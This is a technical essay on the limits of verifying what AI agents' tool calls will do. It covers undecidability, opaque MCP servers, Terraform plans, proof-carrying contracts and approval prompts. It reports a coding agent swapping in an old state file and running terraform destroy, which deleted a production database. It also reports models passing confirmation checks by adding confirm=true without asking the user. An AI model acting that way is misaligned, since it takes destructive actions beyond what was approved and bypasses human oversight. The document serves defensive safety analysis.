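The audits of MCP servers missed some inconsistent tools, and a better checker would miss fewer. But a basic result about computation implies that no checker can be right about every tool, even with all the code and unlimited time. The limit is stricter for a tool on someone else's server, and the argument for it is much simpler.

### Why no analyser is right about every tool

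Suppose someone offers an analyser that reads any tool's code and reports whether the tool can ever delete `report.txt`. The analyser always finishes and is always right. To test this offer, take any program M and build this tool from it:

```text
cleanup_M():
    run M, discarding any changes it makes
    delete report.txt
```

The tool deletes `report.txt` on its second line if M finishes, but never reaches that line if M runs forever. The analyser's report on `cleanup_M` would therefore also show whether M finishes.

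Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program M, whether M finishes or runs forever, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem. If such an analyser existed, somebody could write a program that runs the analyser on its own code and then does the opposite of the answer. That program would loop forever if the answer was "finishes" and stop if the answer was "runs forever", so either answer would be wrong and the analyser can't exist.

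This limit applies to more than deletion. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can always decide correctly whether a program in a general-purpose language has a given property of behavior, unless every program has it or none does. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives the example of whether an agent stays within its refund limit. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "delete". Those are easy to check, but checking them proves much less.

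*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that nobody could classify as safe or unsafe at the time. It checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. People have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so any test run would suggest the program is harmless, but certifying it would require proving the conjecture.

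The example also shows that watching a program can prove it is capable of a forbidden action but can't prove it will never perform one, even after a year without a violation. Pérez-Acle proves that the same asymmetry holds for any kind of machine-checkable evidence. A checker can eventually confirm every violation of a "never" rule, but it can't confirm every program that obeys the rule.

It follows that no analyser can be automatic, always finish, and be both sound and exact for every tool. A bound is exact if it contains all the tool's possible effects and nothing else (B = E). An analyser can still have all these qualities for a limited class of tools, and it can be sound for every tool if its bounds are allowed to be too wide.

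Most programs are also much easier to judge than the ones in these proofs. Pérez-Acle examined all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small artificial language. Methods that give a verdict only on conclusive evidence settled 98.2% of them. Among 2.2 million longer random programs, 1.6% performed the forbidden action, and a 128-step test run caught every violation that Pérez-Acle could establish. These programs had at most 24 instructions and real tools are far larger, so the percentages don't apply to them. But the results support Pérez-Acle's conclusion that the difficulty comes mainly from programs designed to defeat the checker.

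A time limit makes the analysis possible, but it can still be slow. If a host stops every tool after a minute, the analyser can run the tool on a copy of the system for a minute and see what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that an analyser that is always right can't be much faster in the worst case. A program can run the analyser on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts, so any analyser that answers well before the minute is up will be wrong about that program. A test run also covers only one set of arguments and one starting state.

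### What each concession costs

Real analysers lack at least one of these qualities. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, 20 of which are destructive, and the host asks the user about every call that the analyser flags. The host could use either a sound but imprecise analyser or a more selective but unsound one.

| | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive calls flagged | 20 | 17 |
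| Harmless calls flagged | 400 | 10 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 20 of 420 (4.8%) | 17 of 27 (63%) |
| Destructive calls missed | 0 | 3 (15%) |
| Calls that run without a question | 580 | 973 |

The sound analyser asks 393 more questions and prevents three more destructive calls, or 131 questions per call prevented. If each question takes ten seconds, the user spends about 22 minutes to prevent one destructive call. That is easily worth it to save a customer database, but may not be to save a draft email.

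This calculation assumes that the user reads every question carefully, which is doubtful when 95% of the alarms are false. If the user carelessly approves more than three of the 20 destructive calls, the sound analyser prevents less harm than the unsound one would with an attentive user.

An analyser could instead be right whenever it answers but sometimes fail to finish. Suppose it is still running after a minute on 100 of the calls, five of them destructive. The host must then either ask the user about all 100, which adds 95 false alarms, or let them run and miss the five destructive ones. Allowing the analyser not to finish therefore leaves the same choice between false alarms and missed destructive calls.

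Giving up automation means people do some of the work. At five minutes each, the sound analyser's 420 alarms would take one person 35 hours to investigate. It makes more sense for people to review tools than individual calls, because one review of a tool can apply to many later calls.

### Why practical analysers miss things on purpose

Most designers choose the unsound analyser. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 manifesto by Livshits and colleagues, reports that every realistic whole-program analysis tool they knew of for mainstream languages deliberately ignored some possible behaviour. They attributed this choice to engineering rather than ignorance.

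The usual reason is a few language features that let a program do almost anything, such as `eval`. If the analyser can't determine the text that `eval` will run as code, it has to allow for any effect, as with the hook in `archive_logs`, and for a change to any variable. It can then no longer use what it had worked out about those variables, and the rest of the analysis becomes less precise and slower. Many analysers therefore treat `eval` as doing nothing unless they can determine its text in advance. This is a significant omission, because very few large JavaScript programs avoid `eval` entirely.

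Livshits and colleagues call an analysis "soundy" if it covers all possible behaviors for most of the language but deliberately leaves out some for a few features that experts know about. They think this is acceptable for many purposes, such as finding bugs or suggesting code in an editor, as long as the designers publish what they left out. Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz (2015), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer*, add that designers give up soundness to reduce false alarms and the number of annotations programmers have to write.

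A host could use a published list of an analyser's exceptions to decide which bounds to trust. If an analyser is sound except for `eval` and reflection, and a tool and its libraries use neither, then the analyser's bound for that tool is sound. The host could accept such bounds and treat every other tool as able to do anything. This works only if the list is complete. Smaragdakis (2016) warned in a talk that analyses proved sound for a simplified version of a language typically aren't sound for the full language. A malicious tool author could also use the list to choose where to hide a deletion, so the host has to check for the listed features rather than assume they are rare.

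### What defeats an analyser that has the code

Even a complete copy of a tool's code may not contain enough information to determine what a call will do:

| Source of difficulty | Example | Where the missing information is |
|---|---|---|
| Generated code | The tool has a language model write a database query, then runs it | In text that doesn't exist until the call |
| Subprocesses | The tool starts a build script | In another program, perhaps in another language |
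| Plug-ins | The tool loads every file in a folder | In files that somebody may add after the analysis |
| Database triggers | Closing an account deletes its invoices | In the database |
| Dependence on state | The tool deletes logs only when the disk is nearly full | In the state of the system when the call runs |

Dependence on state is the least dangerous of these, because the analyser can include both possibilities and produce a bound that is too wide but sound. The others can make the bound unsound if the analyser doesn't detect them.

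Database triggers are particularly easy to miss. A trigger is a rule stored in a database that runs automatically when certain data changes. Suppose a tool called `close_account` runs only the first of these statements, and an administrator set up the trigger a year ago:

```sql
-- in the tool
UPDATE accounts SET status = 'closed' WHERE id = 17;

-- in the database
CREATE TRIGGER remove_invoices
AFTER UPDATE OF status ON accounts WHEN NEW.status = 'closed'
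BEGIN
    DELETE FROM invoices WHERE account_id = NEW.id;
END;
```

An analyser that reads only the tool's code finds one changed field, but the call also sets off a database trigger that deletes all of the customer's invoices. To detect this, the analyser would need to read the database's triggers too, and its result would hold only until somebody added another trigger.

Generated code also undermines lists of approved tools. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) consider an agent that may call only tools on such a list. If the list includes an interpreter, such as a tool that runs Python, the agent can pass it any program as data and do whatever the interpreter can do, without ever calling an unapproved tool. Franco and Gershenson prove that no algorithm can predict for every input whether such an agent will run a given dangerous program.

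### A remote tool with no visible code

A host that calls another company's server doesn't have the server's code. Suppose two servers each offer an `archive_logs` tool with the same description, inputs and annotations. One only archives old logs, while the other does the same until one day it deletes everything it can reach. Before that day, both give the same reply to every call.

Let V be everything the host can observe before the call. Any method of computing a bound from V must give the same bound for both servers, because V is the same. A sound bound therefore has to include everything the rogue server might do. If G is the set of effects that the server's access permits, the rogue server might do anything in G, so

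G ⊆ B

for any bound B that is sound for every server with that interface. Restrictions can ensure that nothing outside G happens, so the tightest such bound is G itself.

Here the checker lacks information it needs, so a faster computer or a better AI model wouldn't help. This differs from the limit in Rice's theorem and Pérez-Acle's proofs, where the checker has all the information it needs but can't always work out the answer.

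Nor would more testing, because the rogue server can behave well for as long as the tests last. Franco and Gershenson prove a similar result about testing agents. In their model, an agent chooses each action from its last m results, each of which has v possible values. A tester who can only observe the agent's choices may need to try

vᵐ + m − 1

different histories before ruling out a dangerous action. With ten possible values and a memory of six results, that is 1,000,005 histories. If the tester leaves one out, a safe agent and an unsafe one may pass exactly the same tests. A server with a database can remember far more than six results.

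A vendor's reputation, a contract or an independent audit can make a server much less likely to be rogue. This is often a good reason to use the server, but it's evidence about the vendor and doesn't limit what the server can do.

For a remote tool, G includes more than the host's credential allows. The server can keep or pass on anything in the call's arguments, and it can change whatever the vendor already stores. If the vendor stores the user's logs, it can delete all of them even if the credential covers only one directory. The user can limit the loss by keeping a copy elsewhere.

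### Four things a host can't guarantee

Even a host that knows exactly what each call is meant to change can't make some promises about a whole task. Trofimov and Novikov identify four guarantees that no host can give in general if all it can do is send calls and read the replies:

| What the host can't guarantee | Example | What would make it possible |
|---|---|---|
| That it can safely settle a call with an unknown outcome | A payment request times out | A status check, a safe way to retry, or a lasting receipt |
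| That it can repair conflicts between irreversible effects whose order matters | Two agents send a customer different final prices | Something that puts the calls in order before they run |
| That undoing an effect also undoes other people's reactions | A supplier ships goods after an offer that the agent then withdraws | Control over who sees the offer and when |
| That several irreversible effects all happen or none do | The host crashes between two non-refundable bookings | Services that can prepare an action and commit to it later |

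The payment example shows why smarter host software doesn't help. The host can go wrong by paying again, assuming the payment succeeded or requesting a refund, as in three of the eight anomalies described earlier. If it abandons the task instead, the payment may still stand. Waiting avoids these mistakes, but the task may never finish. Cooperating databases can run a recovery procedure to find out what happened, but third-party tools don't usually offer one.

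Trofimov and Novikov present these limits as consequences of their definitions and leave formal proofs to later work. The argument about lost replies is a version of a long-established result about distributed systems, so it is unlikely to be wrong. All four limits disappear if the tools or the systems around them provide the right support, so vendors can do more about them than hosts can.

### Restricting the language and pinning the code

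One response to Rice's theorem is to restrict which tools are accepted. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) points out that a checker may be able to decide what agents' programs do if the agents can write them only in a sufficiently restricted language, though the agents can then express less. Similarly, the Linux kernel runs small extension programs, known as eBPF programs, only if a verifier can prove them safe, which means it rejects some harmless ones.

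Pérez-Acle makes a helpful point about how much such a verifier needs to accept. Let O be the programs that it has to admit and P all the safe programs. The set A that it actually admits only has to satisfy

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

A company that needs 50 tools only needs an analyser that can recognise those 50 as safe, and its developers can rewrite any that fail. But a crude rule may reject many safe ones. Pérez-Acle tested the rule "reject anything that contains the forbidden operation" on small state machines. The rule accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

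This approach assumes that the verifier is correct and that the language's basic operations have only their documented effects. An "update one field" operation would break the second assumption if the database had a trigger like the one on `close_account`.

Pinning keeps a code update from silently invalidating an earlier analysis, though it doesn't make that analysis any better. The host records a cryptographic hash of the code, a short value that in practice changes whenever the code does, and runs only code that matches it. The hash has to cover everything that affects the tool's behaviour, including libraries, plug-ins and configuration files, but it can't cover a database that changes every minute.

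For a remote server, the host also needs evidence of which code is running. Some processors can provide this through remote attestation, a signed report on the software that the machine has loaded. The argument about identical interfaces no longer applies, because attestation adds something to V that differs between the honest server and the rogue one. The host still has to trust the maker of the processor, and somebody still has to analyse the attested code.

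### A proof with every call

Another response is to make someone else find the proof. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997, a program comes with a formal proof that it is safe, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is routine and always finishes. The recipient refuses any program that arrives without a proof, including some that are safe.

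*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies this idea to tool calls. The user and the agent's provider first agree on a formal contract. For each call, the agent, not the tool's author, must then supply a proof that the call will keep to the contract. A program called the Airlock holds the credentials and is the agent's only way to act. It runs a call only if the proof is valid.

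Their example is an agent that arranges a family's trip. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and lets the agent send the passport only to the consulate. Each tool comes with a model, a relation D(i, s, s′) that holds if a call with input i from state s might pass through state s′. Leaving out some details, the agent has to prove that

for every s that fits what the agent can see, and every s′ with D(i, s, s′), s′ satisfies the contract

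Suppose the agent has committed 900 euros and wants to book a room for 850. In the model of the booking tool, a call raises spending by at most the stated amount, so the agent only has to prove that 900 + 850 ≤ 2,000. A room at 1,200 euros would take the total over 2,000, so no valid proof exists and the call doesn't run. If a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, the agent can't prove that the address is the consulate's, so the Airlock blocks the call without having to recognise the email as an attack.

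Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, under seven assumptions, the contract's protection holds whatever the agent does. The failures described here are illustrations based on the travel contract.

| Assumption | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
| The models cover everything the tools can do | The booking service adds and reports a fee that the model doesn't allow for |
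| The contract starts in a permitted state, and the Airlock's own steps keep to it | The Airlock's procedure for ending the contract overspends |
| The Airlock runs as specified | Its operator has changed the software |
| The records continue to match the world | The booking service charges a fee without reporting it |
| The contract's terms are enough to protect the user | The flight and hotel are within budget but on different dates |
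| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent has another network connection |

The assumption about the models is the earlier condition E ⊆ B, with the model in place of B. For an opaque tool, neither the agent nor the Airlock can prove it. If the model leaves out the booking fee, a valid proof based on that model would still let the agent go over budget. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest recording who is accountable for each assumption, possibly the service provider. The user could then hold someone responsible for the charge, but the record wouldn't prevent it.

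They have checked their theorems with the proof assistant Lean, but haven't measured how often agents can find the required proofs in time or how much work the contracts take to write. AI has become much better at formal proofs, so writing accurate models of the tools may be harder than finding the proofs.

### Statistical bounds from past calls

A host could also accept a small, known risk instead of demanding certainty. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates*, Baheri and Wei (2026) use logs of past calls to compute an upper limit on the probability that an agent causes irreversible harm during a task.

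They first reduce the agent's situation to a few true-or-false facts, such as "has permission to write" and "is in a protected directory". Each combination of facts is a state. For each state and type of call, they estimate from the logs how likely each next state is, and they allow for error in that estimate. If a call has k possible next states and n recorded outcomes, the estimated probabilities may differ from the true ones by a total of at most

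√( (2 / n) · ln( (2ᵏ − 2) · R / δ ) )

where R is the number of combinations of state and call, and δ is the accepted chance that any of the estimates falls outside its limit. With two possible next states, R = 100 and δ = 0.05, each probability could be off by about 20 percentage points after 100 observations but only about 3 after 4,000.

The method then works backwards from the end of the task to find the highest risk that any sequence of permitted calls could produce under any probabilities within those limits. If that risk is above the user's limit, the method forbids more calls until the risk is low enough. The result holds for any agent that makes only permitted calls, so a company can replace its AI model without repeating the analysis.

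Baheri and Wei tested this in a simulated file system, using logs that contained no harm. A simpler method that assumed the logs reflected the true risk certified zero risk and forbade nothing, and an adversarial agent then caused harm every time. Their method forbade 4.2% of the combinations of state and call, and the adversary caused no harm. They also ran a scripted agent and six configurations of small language models for 150 episodes each. Without their method's filter, the share of episodes that ended in harm ranged from zero to 84.7%, depending on the agent. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm.

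The certificate also depends on several assumptions:

- The chosen facts capture everything about the past that affects what a call does next.
- Harm is permanent, and the agent can always stop safely.
- A tool responds in the same way whichever agent calls it.
- Somebody has listed every state that each call could lead to.

The list of possible next states is itself an effect bound. Baheri and Wei explain that including too many states is harmless, but leaving out a possible one breaks the guarantee. The logs can show how often a tool deletes files, but someone must already know that it might delete them.

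Logs can sometimes show that the chosen facts are inadequate. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact that records whether the user had confirmed, a statistical test detected a problem in four of the seven cases it could examine. But passing the test doesn't prove that the facts are sufficient. The method also assumes that a tool's behaviour doesn't change over time. A vendor could replace the code behind `archive_logs` overnight, and the certificate would stay the same even though the host's logs described the old code.

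## Does execution match the plan?

A plan is more current than a certificate based on old logs, because the tool computes it from its current code and the current state shortly before the call. But it's still a prediction. HashiCorp says Terraform's planning step is meant to predict the "approximate effect" of applying a change. An approximation can be a sound bound if it errs only by including too much, but users and researchers have documented plans that also leave changes out.

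### Plans that list too much

In a support article, HashiCorp shows how a plan can list a change that never happens. The example has two resources and a data source, which is a part of the configuration that only reads information:

```text
hero1    text = "Wonder Woman"
heroes   reads a file that contains "Batman", but only after hero1 is finished
hero2    text = whatever heroes reads
```

The setting `depends_on` makes `heroes` wait for `hero1`. If the user changes the text of `hero1` to "Superman", Terraform must make that change before it reads the file, so the text of `hero2` is unknown in the plan, which ends with "2 to change". During the apply, Terraform changes `hero1`, reads the file, finds that it still contains "Batman" and leaves `hero2` unchanged.

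This plan was sound, and at worst the extra entry briefly confused the user. The article's other example is worse, because `hero2` uses the text as its identifier and a new identifier would force a replacement. Terraform destroys `hero2`, then reads the file, finds the same identifier as before and creates `hero2` again. Execution matches the plan exactly, but the replacement was unnecessary. If `hero2` had been a database, its data would have been lost. HashiCorp recommends removing `depends_on` in both cases, because Terraform can determine the order from the reference to `heroes`.

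### Plans that leave something out

Omissions are more dangerous, because the user never gets a chance to object. A common source is provisioners, which are commands or scripts that Terraform runs after it creates a resource or before it destroys one, for example to install software on a new server. HashiCorp's *Perform post-apply operations* warns that Terraform can't predictably model what they do. The *Provisioners* page for OpenTofu, an open-source offshoot of Terraform, explains that "they can in principle take any action."

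The hook in `archive_logs` had the same problem. A sound analyser would widen the bound to "may change anything", but Terraform leaves the script's effects out of the plan. Applying a plan that shows "1 to add" could therefore also run a script that empties a database. A pipeline can guard against this by searching the configuration for provisioners and sending any run that includes one to a person for review.

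An expected effect can also fail to happen. If someone deletes a resource's whole block from the configuration, the cleanup script inside it disappears too, so Terraform destroys the resource without running the script.

The cloud service may also delete more than the plan lists. AWS's *Retaining automated backups* explains that customers who delete a database can keep its automatic backups, but according to GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances*, Terraform deletes them by default. The plan to replace `orders` would count one deletion, and at most a setting among the database's attributes would indicate that the backups would be deleted too. AWS advises customers who want to keep a backup longer to copy it to a manual snapshot, which stays until they delete it.

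Microsoft's Azure groups resources into containers called resource groups, and an organisation's policies can add resources to a group without Terraform's involvement. Deleting the group could then delete resources that no plan listed. Since version 3.0, the Azure provider by default refuses to delete a group that still contains resources. Azure Verified Modules' *Setting prevent_deletion_if_contains_resources* tells module authors to turn this protection off in tests, because policies might add resources during a run and make the cleanup fail. That's reasonable for a test account, but in production the failure protects the unlisted resources.

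The software that computes the plan can have bugs as well. In *Metamorphic Testing for Infrastructure-as-Code Engines*, Spielmann, Zakhour and colleagues (2026) cite a report that Terraform lost track of a dependency between two resources, which left the order of operations undefined. They warn that such an error can leave infrastructure in the wrong state while the run appears to succeed.

To look for these errors, researchers generated different sequences of changes that should all produce the same infrastructure, ran them with simulated providers and compared the results. Their tests executed 98 statements in Terraform's code, and 1,313 in its competitor Pulumi's, that the official tests had missed. Terraform's developers adopted three of the tests. The results reveal gaps in the official tests but don't show that many plans are wrong, so I would worry much more about provisioners and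 backups.

### When the world changes before the apply

Someone may approve a plan minutes or days after Terraform made it. Saved plans have some protection against becoming outdated in that time, according to a reply in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*. The state file has a lineage, which stays the same across versions, and a serial number, which increases whenever Terraform saves a changed version. A saved plan records both, and Terraform refuses to apply it if either differs from the latest state file.

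| What happens after Terraform makes the plan | Does this check stop the apply? |
|---|---|
| Another Terraform run changes a resource in the same state file | Yes, even if the change has nothing to do with the plan |
| An engineer changes a resource on the AWS website | No, because the state file stays the same |
| A customer adds data to a database that the plan deletes | No, for the same reason |

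The check compares two versions of Terraform's own record, not the record with the real resources. Suppose a plan enlarges a server from small to medium. While the plan awaits approval, the website gets busy and an engineer makes the server large outside Terraform. The apply then shrinks it to medium while the website is busy. Terraform's consistency checks still succeed because the final size matches the plan, even though the user approved enlarging the server.

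Terraform does detect some changes to its own inputs. In the GitHub bug report *Terraform reports an "inconsistent final plan" if a templatefile changes*, a user's configuration read a text file that changed when the user removed a server. Terraform stopped with an error because the second plan, made during the apply, no longer matched the first.

According to IBM, Terraform plans since version 1.2 mention changes made outside Terraform only if they are directly related to something the plan would modify, so a plan may not list everything others have changed.

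Making a new plan just before the apply, and going ahead only if it matches the approved one, would have caught the change to the server. This shortens the time between plan and apply from days to seconds, but something could still change in those seconds.

### Runs that stop halfway

Cloud services have rules that Terraform doesn't check. For example, Azure requires a virtual machine and its network card to be in the same region. Qiu, Kon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs* that Terraform accepts a configuration that breaks this rule, and the error appears only during deployment. By then some resources may already exist, and undoing the work can be slow because creating a single resource sometimes takes hours.

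The Zodiac tool generates candidate rules of this kind from patterns in public Terraform projects. It then tests each candidate by deploying two similar configurations, one that follows the rule and one that breaks it. It keeps the rule if the first deployment succeeds and the second fails. Zodiac found more than 500 rules for 52 types of Azure resource, and more than 200 public projects that broke at least one. Its results also helped fix four official usage examples.

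Later work deploys the configuration itself to find such errors. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) describes a template that passes a syntax checker but fails when the cloud tries to create the machine, because it refers to an outdated machine image. The paper's system deploys what a language model has written and returns any errors to the model. *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026) reports that such feedback made deployments succeed more often, but that the configurations matched users' intentions and security requirements far less often than they deployed successfully. A trial deployment also has real effects, so it needs to run in an account where they do no harm.

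A run that stops early may still have made only planned changes. If Terraform deleted `orders` and then failed to create its replacement, every change it made would have been in the plan, but the user would have no database. Whoever approves a plan therefore has to be able to accept the result wherever the run might stop.

An accident in February 2026 combined several of these problems. The blogger alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes using Claude Code to deploy a website with Terraform:

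1. The state file was still on an old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and planned to create a long list of resources.
2. The blogger noticed this and cancelled the apply, but Terraform had already created some of them.
3. While the agent was deleting the duplicates, the blogger copied over the old Terraform folder. The agent replaced the current state file with the one from that folder, which listed the production systems of an online course platform.
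4. The agent ran `terraform destroy`, which deleted the platform's database, network and servers. The automatic backups went too.

AWS found a backup that the customer couldn't see and restored the database 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows.

The plan in the first step was correct for an empty state file, and its odd length was the only warning. In the last step, a plan would have listed the production database, but the command ran with automatic approval, so nobody had to read one. Even someone who read the plan carefully might not have expected to lose the backups. The blogger has since stopped letting agents run Terraform commands and reviews every plan by hand.

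### Planning can have effects of its own

To make a plan, Terraform runs programs called providers on the same machine, and some data sources also run code at this stage. HashiCorp treats the configuration as trusted during both planning and applying, and Terraform doesn't try to defend against malicious providers or modules (reusable packages of configuration). A plan therefore can't serve as a safety check on an untrusted configuration.

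HashiCorp intends people to review the modules and providers after `init` downloads them and before the plan runs. In Terraform versions 1.0.8 to 1.5.6, however, a malicious configuration could write arbitrary files during `init` itself. HashiCorp fixed this in version 1.5.7. Its hosted products run `init` and the plan together, so their users have to review the code beforehand.

This matters for hosts that let an agent write configurations and request plans but let only a pipeline apply them. Such an agent may be able to cause effects by requesting a plan, before anyone approves a change. The pipeline should make plans on an isolated machine with read-only credentials, and accept only modules and providers from an approved list.

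### The same faults in agents' tools

Previews in agents' own tools are much less mature than Terraform's. Tan and colleagues cite a 2024 report about version 0.68.0 of aider, a coding tool that edits files with a language model. A user wanted to see a patch before accepting it, but `--show-diffs` changed the files and adding `--dry-run` produced no patch, which Tan and colleagues list as a design limitation. A maintainer discussed a workaround in which aider would edit a temporary copy of the project, much like Cordon's shadow copy of the workspace.

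The `DryRun` handler in ETAS avoids the unwanted edit but can still give a misleading preview. If the program reads a file after the handler intercepts a write to it, the program gets the old text, and a model that bases its next step on that text may act differently than it would in a real run. The effect row still covers both runs, but the preview shows only the dry run. A more elaborate handler could store the new text and return it to later reads.

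Agents also act on information that may have changed since they read it. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied it with 66 tasks from AgentDojo, such as handling email and bank payments. By their reading, 56 of the tasks included a step that relied on something the agent had read earlier and that could have changed since. They tried three remedies with GPT-4o, which is now an old model:

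| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewrite the user's request to discourage such plans | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| Have a model label risky pairs of tools, and halt the agent when it uses one | Caught 25% of the vulnerable reference solutions and 14% of the agent's own vulnerable plans |
| Combine the two tools into one | The average gap between the calls fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

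With all three, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The detector was only slightly better than guessing on the agent's own plans, probably because it was given the tools' descriptions but not the task. The study counted opportunities for harm, not actual harm.

Combining the tools worked best, but if the check and the action happen within a tenth of a second, nobody can review anything in between. If a person must approve the action, the host needs a tool that can reject the call when the relevant data has changed since the plan was made.

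There is little other research on this. The 2026 survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* found only two papers on the problem. The other paper examined ten open-source browser agents and found that web pages can change between an agent's plan and its click, and that attackers can exploit this.

### Can a language model predict the outcome instead?

Most tools have no dry run, but a host could instead ask a language model what a call is likely to do. An early version of this idea is ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2024), which uses a language model to simulate tools so that researchers can look for risky behaviour in agents. A wrong prediction does little damage in such a test, but a user could lose data if a host relied on it to approve a real call.

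Training improves such predictions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a language model to simulate the environments that agents work in. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the model's stated predictions of what would happen next were right 69.9% of the time before this training and 78.3% afterwards. In one task, the trained model correctly predicted that a change to a mail server's routing wouldn't work, because the server rejects unknown recipients before it checks the routing. The model then found the right fix.

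This is useful to an agent choosing its next step, but it's far from a sound bound. More than a fifth of the predictions were wrong, and the figure covers only steps where the model made an explicit prediction. If errors were independent, the model would get ten predictions in a row right about 9% of the time. A command's output also may not show its effects, since a successful deletion often prints nothing.

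Using predictions to choose between plans adds another source of error. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) had an agent plan its moves in a multiplayer game simulated by a language model, then replayed them in the real game. The plans did better in the simulation than in the real game. When the agent compared more candidate moves, the predicted benefit grew but the real one did not, because an agent that picks the move with the best prediction tends to pick one whose prediction is too optimistic. The simulation helped mainly when the other players' moves were known in advance, and a host rarely has that information about other users of a shared calendar or database.

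Agents don't always use predictions well. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), agents succeeded less often on tasks where they consulted a predictive model more. This doesn't prove that consulting it hurt them, because they may have consulted it more on hard tasks.

The larger problem is missing information about what determines a call's result. *MLE-World* (2026) predicts what a machine-learning program will output. Its model receives the program and details of the data, the available libraries and the time limit, because the outcome depends on all of them. It also estimates how likely each outcome is, which would let a host ask the user when the prediction is uncertain. A host has much less information to give a model about an opaque tool. *Lookahead-R* (2026) predicts the results of tool calls, including error messages, from the user's request,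 the tool's description and the history so far. Such a model can't distinguish between two servers with identical descriptions.

A host can use a model's prediction of what a tool call will change to add a warning, but not to remove one. If the model predicts that `archive_logs` will delete files, the host can ask the user first, and a wrong prediction only leads to an unneeded question. If the model predicts no deletions, the tool may still delete files, because the prediction reflects what tools with that description usually do.

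### When a plan is a true bound

Let d₀ be the state from which the tool made the plan and d₁ the state when execution starts. Let B be the set of changes that the plan allows, with an unknown value standing for any value. As before, Δ(a, d) is the set of effects a call with arguments a can have from state d. The plan is a sound bound on the call if

Δ(a, d₀) ⊆ B and Δ(a, d₁) ⊆ Δ(a, d₀)

The first condition requires the plan to cover everything the call can cause, including the effects of scripts and whatever the service does in response. The second holds if nothing that affects the call's behaviour has changed since the plan was made. Nobody can freeze a busy system while someone reads the plan, so in practice the tool has to take the plan as its input, check that it still applies, and stop if it doesn't.

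For the two-part version of `archive_logs`, the requirements would be:

| Requirement | How the tool could meet it |
|---|---|
| Making the plan changes nothing | `plan_archive` runs with read-only access |
| The plan lists every consequence | The tool runs no hooks, or the plan lists a hook's effects as unknown |
| The plan still applies | The plan records a hash of each log, and `apply_archive` stops if one has changed |
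| Execution does only what the plan lists | `apply_archive` deletes the named files instead of searching the directory again |
| Stopping early does no harm | `apply_archive` checks each compressed copy before it deletes the original |

The last requirement isn't needed for soundness, but without it a crash could destroy a log that has no usable copy. The hash check and the deletion also have to happen together, for example while the file is locked, or a program could add lines to the log between them.

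A host can't confirm that a remote server meets these requirements, but it can sometimes enforce part of the plan. Suppose the logs are in the user's own cloud storage and the tool belongs to another company. The host can give `plan_archive` a read-only credential. After the user approves the plan, the host can give `apply_archive` a credential that covers only the files in the plan, if the storage service supports permissions that narrow. The storage service would then reject any attempt by the tool to delete a third log.

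## Does knowing the effects prevent harm?

An accurate declaration or plan prevents harm only if someone or something acts on it. A person can refuse the call, the host can block it, or the model can ask first or decide not to make it. In 2026, several research groups measured how often this happens.

### Who asks before a destructive call?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but it doesn't specify whether the host or the server must ask for approval. The host can show a prompt before it forwards the call. The server can also ask through elicitation, a feature that lets it send a question for the host to show the user. Yao and colleagues examined both hosts and servers in the November 2026 audit that also looked for false safety labels.

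An estimated 90% of the destructive tools in the official registry have no confirmation step on the server (95% interval 82–95%). Another 8.9% have only a check that the model can pass by itself, for example by adding `confirm=true` to the call. In one test where a user asked for a note to be deleted, the model sent `confirm=true` with its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had requested it and without consulting the user. Fewer than 1% of destructive tools prompt a person to confirm. About 20% have a destructive hint but no step that prompts the user.

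Even these tools often depend on the host. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that ask for confirmation through elicitation by default. If the host can't show the question, 30 of them run anyway, 100 accept a flag from the model instead, and only 38 refuse. A server can't detect whether the host has already asked, so its developers have to guess. One server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

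Of 41 popular open-source hosts, 32 have no approval step by default, including 16 of the 25 applications and all 16 SDKs (libraries for building agents). Seven hosts, such as VS Code and Gemini CLI, ask for approval before ordinary MCP calls. Qwen Code leaves the decision to a language model, and Codex CLI bases it on the tool's annotations. On the other 39 hosts, a destructive hint changed nothing, because the seven that ask would have asked anyway and the other 32 ignored it. A read-only label can matter more, since VS Code skips its prompt for tools that have one.

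These are default settings, and many users change them. Commercial products may also be more careful than open-source ones. When Yao and colleagues added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, the share of cases without approval fell from 60.7% to 47.5%, though they had to rely on documentation for those seven.

Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) found similar results in a larger survey, *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*. They used a language model to classify the code of 1,723 applications from GitHub. Only 37.2% can hold a tool call until the user approves it. More of them, 90.8%, keep a log, which helps the user find out what happened but doesn't prevent it.

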